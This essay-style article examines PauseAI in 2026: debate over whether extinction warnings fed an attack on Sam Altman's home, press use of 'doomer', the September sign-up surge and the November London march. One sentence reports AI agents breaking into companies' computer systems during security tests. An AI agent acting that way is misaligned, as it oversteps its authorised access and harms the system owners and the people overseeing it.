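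PauseAI's statement argued that without organised, peaceful movements, frightened people would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. Valerie Sizemore, a co-leader of Stop AI, similarly wanted to give people "something other than violence to do". This argument is plausible, but the suspect doesn't fit it well, because he had found two such groups and took part in nothing PauseAI organised. Stop AI's rule kept talk of violence off its forum, but it may also have sent away someone who needed talking to.

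Mauro Lubrano, a University of Bath lecturer who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, objected to conflating people who want to destroy technology by force with those who want regulation or a pause, though he thought it was easy to do. He cited the Luddites, the 19th-century English textile workers, who in his account turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about machinery. On that view, dismissing peaceful critics as technophobes makes violence more likely.

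The comparison with the Luddites is loose, since they were losing their livelihoods, while the suspect allegedly feared human extinction. Lubrano's distinction is more convincing, because PauseAI wants a treaty, which only governments can make, and killing an executive would not make one more likely.

Wright, a journalist who writes the NonZero newsletter, thought people were not morally responsible for violence their words provoked if they had neither espoused it nor meant to encourage it. He still thought it was fair to ask whether some kinds of speech make violence more likely. If they do, he saw no reason to give Yudkowsky's arguments more weight as a cause than the sight of rich people blocking regulation. He cited OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who had donated $50 million to a political fund that fights regulation.

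Nearly everyone in the dispute blamed the attack on something they already disliked. Altman first suspected a long New Yorker investigation of his honesty, published a few days before the attack. He called it "incendiary", then took the word back.

To show that rhetoric caused this attack, an investigator would need to know what the suspect read, when he read it, and whether he was already thinking about violence. There is some evidence of what he read. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), a Washington Post article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that a Substack account in his name had posted about Yudkowsky's book. But he had also reportedly called for "Luigi'ing some tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is charged with murdering the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. So he may have taken the idea for the attack from a case unrelated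 to AI.

The defendant's lawyer told the bail hearing that he had begun seeing a psychiatrist in February 2026 and had more than one diagnosis. Posts that grow more urgent over several months could reflect radicalisation, a worsening illness, or both, since a person in psychosis may build delusions out of whatever he has been reading. The trial may not settle this. Prosecutors have complained that the defence blacked out most of a doctor's report.

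One man's history is not enough to establish Weiss-Blatt's general claim. Researchers would have to compare people who had heard warnings of extinction with similar people who had not, and see whether more of them became violent. Nobody in the dispute offered such a comparison, which would be hard to make because attacks are very rare and the warnings are widespread. People could also have been frightened by these warnings without having heard of PauseAI, since some came from OpenAI. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* quoted Altman's earlier remark that the bad case for AI was "lights-out for all of us".

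### Who says "doomer"

When PauseAI was new in 2023, Euronews called it an "activist group", Wired a "protest group" and Politico a "rag-tag group". Headline writers were not yet using "doomer". By the London march of February 2026, one marcher was complaining about "doomer anti AGI rhetoric", so people who disliked the AI companies were using the word too. The attack made the word much more prominent.

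| Source, April 2026 | Whose word it is | Who the "doomers" are |
|---|---|---|
| Fortune's headline on Lozano and Oyekanmi | Fortune's | The suspect |
| Feiner, The Verge | A White House adviser's, quoted | People who warn of extinction |
| Fortune, on PauseAI and Stop AI | Weiss-Blatt's, quoted | Yudkowsky and others like him |
| Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026) | Online critics', with "so-called" | People who think AI an existential threat |
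| Wright | His own | Yudkowsky and people who share his fears |
| Gizmodo | Its own, and an OpenAI executive's | AI executives; in the OpenAI executive's usage, AI's pessimists |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer | Political funds' and industry figures', quoted | The AI safety community |

Fortune's headline described the suspect as "a 20-year-old AI doomer". The Associated Press text beneath it never uses the word "doomer" and describes him as "opposed to artificial intelligence". The Oregon broadcaster OPB ran much of the same text under a plain headline about the attempted murder charge (*Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026). An editor therefore chose the label, which the reporters' facts did not require.

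Most of the people journalists quoted using the word "doomer" had a stake in the AI industry or in the policy fight over it. Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser, told "the doomers" to look at "what they have helped incite". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said doomers have a "very, very negative and dark view of humanity". David Sacks, a former White House AI official who had just launched his own political fund, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. Their interests help to explain why the word spread so quickly, but don't make the radicalisation argument wrong.

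"Doomer" suggests a gloomy temperament as well as a belief, and it leaves out what the person wants to do. The word fits anyone who expects extinction, whether they might lobby for a treaty, give up hope or turn to violence. Lehane's version also describes PauseAI poorly, because its members are afraid of machines and trust governments to agree on a worldwide halt, which is if anything an optimistic view of humanity.

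In its statement on the attack, PauseAI disputed the suggestion that its members are a fringe, citing Stuart Russell's view that concern about advanced AI is the consensus among the field's foremost experts. It did not argue about the word "doomer" itself. According to the Washington Post article that the Inquirer reprinted, most experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. Both can be right, because an expert may take the risk seriously without thinking it imminent. The difference matters for PauseAI because its founder warned in 2023 that a superintelligence might be a couple of months away.

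PauseAI's later essay *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* called for cooperation "grounded in solutions not despair" and said that violence was both against the group's aims and "morally wrong". Elmore expected the confusion to fade as the public learned more about AI and found it "not so easy to paint [all of us] with one brush". By 16 April, three days after the "AI doomer" headline, Fortune's writers had become more careful, referring to "so-called 'AI doomers'" and pointing out that a milder hostility to AI was far more widespread.

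## Wider press attention since September 2026 and its effect on the public

In September 2026, the risk of human extinction from AI became general news. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI was advancing so fast that it could soon wipe out humanity, as Ginnia Cheng recounted in Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*. Another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026). Newspapers also reported that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into companies' computer systems. Anthropic alone had disclosed four such cases since the end of July, all during security tests.

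### A surge of sign-ups

PauseAI had caused none of this, but it responded quickly. PauseAI UK protested at the gates of Downing Street in the middle of the month. In *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, Foot (2026) wrote in the Westminster Extra, a London local paper, that tens of thousands of people had "signed up to the campaign in recent days". Tom Foot's preview of the 2025 protest at Google DeepMind had not mentioned extinction, but this time the word was in his headline.

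He gave no source for the figure, which presumably came from PauseAI UK, and didn't say whether signing up meant joining, signing a petition or leaving an email address. Earlier in the year, in the comments on *One year of PauseAI UK*, Joseph Miller had counted about 20 volunteers who gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who would fairly reliably turn up when asked. The increase was very large, even if most of the newcomers did very little.

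Miller told Foot that only he and the organiser, Alistair Stewart, attended the first London protest in 2023. He described three years of steady growth and then a week in which "it has all completely changed". He credited Coxon with the change.

Foot reported the risk as a 10 per cent chance of extinction "by the end of the decade", but Hubinger had said more than 10 per cent within a decade, which means by 2036 rather than 2030. The paper may have combined Hubinger's figure with a deadline from elsewhere in the same article, where Miller summarised Coxon as saying that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The change makes the estimate much more alarming, because it assigns almost the same risk to less than half the time.

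IBTimes UK also dated the protest to Wednesday 16 September, while Foot dated it to the Tuesday. Tuesday seems more likely, unless protesters came on both days, because Foot quoted Miller speaking at the protest and IBTimes UK used a stock photograph. IBTimes UK told readers beneath its headline that experts "remain split on likelihood and timing", but Foot did not.

### The march of 21 November

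PauseAI UK's next big march went from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street on Saturday 21 November. PauseAI had called it its largest rally to date. The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı put the crowd at "hundreds" in *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*. The Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS reported nearly a thousand marchers, most of them young, in *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*. Mills also gave a figure of about 1,000, so the higher number may be the organisers' own. The two reports may not conflict, since "hundreds" could mean 900. It is unclear how much space British newspapers gave the march.

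The two foreign reports differ more over what the marchers wanted. Anadolu Ajansı reported that they wanted stricter regulation. Its article doesn't mention a treaty or explicitly refer to extinction, though one placard called AI, roughly, the stupidest way to die. It also translates PauseAI's name with a Turkish verb that means "stop" rather than "pause", which makes the group sound like its Californian offshoot, Stop AI. CiudadCCS said that PauseAI UK wanted an international treaty to temporarily halt the training of the most advanced models. It quoted a marcher who wanted a worldwide ban on superintelligence and compared such a ban to the one on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

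A thousand people would be more than three times the February crowd, which PauseAI UK had aimed only to double. But the branch had already estimated, very roughly, that attendance at its protests doubled every seven months, though Miller did not want anyone to treat that number as precise. From 300 people at the end of February, that trend gives about 700 by late November (300 × 2^(8.7/7) ≈ 710), so the autumn's news added perhaps 300 marchers. If only PauseAI's half of the February crowd counts, the trend gives about 350, which makes the news look far more important.

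Either way, few of the people who signed up in September joined the march. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, at most about one in twenty of them marched, even if everyone on the march had signed up. Some of the rest presumably live far from London.

Two weeks later, Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug organised a march of hundreds of people along the same route, behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. One placard read "Stop AI before it stops us". Anyone who saw only a photograph could easily take this for another PauseAI march. On its sign-up page, Pull the Plug invited people to march in blocs, including climate, anti-racist and trade union ones, whereas PauseAI UK tries to stay strictly non-partisan.

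### Too few protesters, or too many

Miller saw a surge, but a German feature published on 16 September, Walsroder Zeitung's *Warum die Sorge vor KI nur wenige Menschen auf die Straße treibt* (2026), was about why worry about AI drives so few people onto the streets. PauseAI had just demonstrated in Berlin, after the heads of large AI companies warned about superintelligence, and the newspaper called the demonstration one of the first rallies of its kind in Germany.

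The article opens with Benjamin Schmidt, a 30-year-old who gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics to become an activist. As a student, he thought a machine smarter than people was at least 50 years away. He also assumed that nobody would be foolish enough to build a computer they could not control, and that if somebody did, other people would deal with it. His old assumption is a decent answer to the headline's question, because someone who holds it can believe in the danger and still stay at home.

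Cheng's feature in Huck, a British magazine, also begins with one person's fear. Laiba Rehman, a PauseAI volunteer, has put her astrophysics studies on hold because she thinks AI could cause human extinction within two years. She cries about it a few times a week. Cheng adds that Rehman is "no technophobe". The press was already using this kind of introduction in 2023, when Wired introduced PauseAI's founder in tears. Cheng's article then turns, with the words "Forget killer robots", to job losses, which the magazine expects its readers to fear.

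In the United States, some conservative writers thought there was already too much alarm. *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026), published on the website Legal Insurrection, covered protests in San Francisco, in Bellevue near Seattle, and in Poland. Eastman put "protests" in quotation marks and called the San Francisco marchers "a small but vocal contingent". Five days later, Welborn (2026) used the same headline on Hot Air, another conservative site.

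These stories can't simply be counted as coverage of PauseAI, because San Francisco has other groups with similar aims. The day before the march that Eastman described, protesters gathered outside Dreamforce, a large software conference in the city. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026), a local television report, named that rally after Stop the AI Race, the separate campaign behind the city's March protest.

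The charge that the panic was manufactured is still worth testing on PauseAI, which organises openly. Matching T-shirts show that someone planned a protest, which is true of nearly every protest. To manufacture the panic, the organisers would also have had to create the fear. PauseAI UK's entire budget was about £100,000 a year, and in early 2026 it had only enough money to last until the end of June. One resignation increased sign-ups more than three years of its protests did.

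Foot's sceptics suspected the AI companies instead, wondering whether the warnings were a marketing ploy. Miller thought this "totally understandable" but wrong, and a resignation in protest does seem unlikely to be marketing.

### How coverage is supposed to lead to a pause

According to PauseAI's *Theory of Change*, protests make the public more aware of the risks and more supportive of a pause, and they bring in new members. Because the subject is fairly new, PauseAI expects even small protests to get "very good media coverage". It expects public awareness to come first, then public support, and then a sense of responsibility among politicians, who will then start negotiating the treaty PauseAI wants.

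PauseAI UK relies much less on persuasion. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, it explained that other organisations already spend heavily on mass communication, and that it expected its growth to come mainly from AI progress. It pictures the amount of evidence people need before they worry about superhuman AI as a bell curve, with more people reaching their threshold as AI improves. The branch's job is to organise the people who are already worried. After a "warning shot", an AI incident serious enough to alarm the public, its volunteers would contact every major British newspaper and urge journalists to mention a global pause agreement.

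In its most ambitious scenario, protests keep doubling until an AI catastrophe brings a million people to Westminster and the prime minister agrees to open negotiations. One commenter put the chance of this at 0.5%, multiplying a 50% chance that protests would keep doubling by a 10% chance of a catastrophe and a 10% chance that the government would respond. Miller replied that the last two were not independent, because a government would be fairly likely to act after a catastrophe, and he raised the chance of a catastrophe to 30%. If "fairly likely" means 50%, Miller's estimate comes to 7.5%. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how a government would respond to a catastrophe, which no protest has yet tested.

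The events of September were much milder than a catastrophe, but they fit the British branch's account better than the global one because worrying news came first and people then looked for a group to turn to. The branch had predicted this and counted its name and high search ranking among its most important assets.

### Whether protests produce coverage

*Go Mobilize*, the 2023 comparison with protests against genetically modified crops, supports PauseAI's claim that small protests can get a lot of attention. Its main AI example is a May 2023 protest outside University College London, where Sam Altman was speaking. Many outlets covered the protest, but Altman was on a world tour and had met the prime minister the day before, so journalists wanted a story about AI policy anyway.

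Foot and IBTimes UK both reported the September 2026 protest at Downing Street as a response to the warnings from Anthropic's researchers. When reporters are already interested in the subject, a protest can give them a photograph and someone to quote, and it can add the proposal for a pause to a story that would otherwise only describe a danger. It is much less clear that a protest can get editors interested when they aren't already.

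### Whether coverage produces worried voters

The GM case suggests that hostile coverage can change opinion quickly. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. *Go Mobilize* attributed this more to the tone of the reports than to their number. Until 2020, only about 5% of articles about AI emphasised existential risk, while 39% emphasised everyday benefits, so the tone could still change considerably.

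The comparison has limits. The author had taken part in AI protests, as the study discloses, and had spent 70 to 80 hours on the history of GM crops but about ten more on lessons for AI. Other events, including mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, were also frightening Europeans about food and biology at the time.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) cites earlier research in which media coverage influenced public opinion, especially about new technologies that people have little experience of. Many people use chatbots and can check stories about them against that experience, but nobody can check a story about extinction this way.

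Experiments give more direct evidence. *Go Mobilize* mentions an experiment by the Existential Risk Observatory in which people became more supportive of a pause after seeing media items about extinction risk, but it gives no sample size or figures. The Observatory is not neutral, as its director co-wrote the 2023 TIME essay with PauseAI's founder.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives figures for a talk rather than a news item. The researchers surveyed 89 people before and after a March 2026 event at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, asking how likely unimpeded AI development was to cause extinction or severe disempowerment.

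| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of the risk | 50% | 70% |
| Share who thought reducing the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |

Of the people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. This is encouraging for PauseAI if its coverage reaches newcomers. But the audience had chosen to come, already thought the risk was as likely as not, and heard a talk, a two-sided conversation and a question session. A single short news report about a march probably has a much smaller effect.

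Polls also raise doubts about whether coverage of PauseAI created its current public support. In autumn 2023, Campaign for AI Safety (2023) reported a British poll by YouGov for Control AI, a group that campaigns for strict regulation. In it, 60% favoured a global ban on AI smarter than humans, and 74% thought it crucial to prevent AI from exceeding human abilities. Control AI had an interest in the result, but *Go Mobilize* cites American surveys from the same year with similar results. About 45% of respondents thought AI could cause human extinction, and over half would support a pause on some kinds of AI development. PauseAI was then only a few months old and its protests were tiny, so it can hardly have produced this support.

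The idea of slowing AI down did not depend on PauseAI. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024 and drew on interviews with 57 AI professionals. It found that whether to slow down or speed up AI development was one of the main questions through which people made sense of AI.

*Go Mobilize* cites a survey in which fewer than 0.5% of Americans named AI as the most important political issue in 2023. It doubts that reasoned arguments about risk would change this, and criticises the slogan "10% chance of extinction is too high". It advises protesters to talk about injustice, such as the hypocrisy of executives who acknowledge the danger but keep building AI. PauseAI UK has mostly not taken this advice. It aims for a measured tone and positive imagery, and the placards on its November march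 included "Not too late to regulate".

The September surge doesn't necessarily prove the advice wrong, even though a bare 10% estimate was at the centre of it. PauseAI had used almost the same number in its press release for the Brussels protest of May 2023, which drew five people. By September 2026, however, AI agents had broken into real companies, and the warning came from Coxon, who had given up his job at Anthropic over it. *Go Mobilize* had suggested that a strike by AI safety researchers might be the kind of symbolic event that sets off a mass movement, and Coxon's resignation comes close to that.

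### Whether worried voters move politicians

On the Tuesday of the Downing Street protest, Louise Haigh, Prime Minister Andy Burnham's deputy, told the annual conference of Britain's trade unions that the government needed to "heed the warnings". Foot reported that she meant warnings from people "at the forefront" of developing the technology, a description that fits Coxon and Hubinger better than the protesters. Haigh said the government was ready to work with international partners, but she called for "guard-rails" rather than a pause.

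PauseAI UK's clearest results in Parliament came before the surge and did not depend on the press. It proposed the debate on AI safety that MPs held in December 2025, and it sent all MPs a memo beforehand. Miller believes three MPs used its notes in their speeches. One of the three, Iqbal Mohamed, later tabled an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that PauseAI UK had proposed. Other efforts reached few people. Its documentary screening in Parliament drew two MPs, one member of the House of Lords and four or five staff.

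Tens of thousands of new supporters could make such lobbying far more effective if they write to their MPs, which is easier than spending a day in London. It is too early to tell whether they will. CiudadCCS reported that the House of Commons Library noted in mid-October that Britain still had no law specifically regulating AI. Europe's unofficial moratorium on new GM crops came about three years after public opposition first rose sharply. Opponents of GM food had Green parties and other allies inside several governments, and a national government could act without waiting for a treaty.
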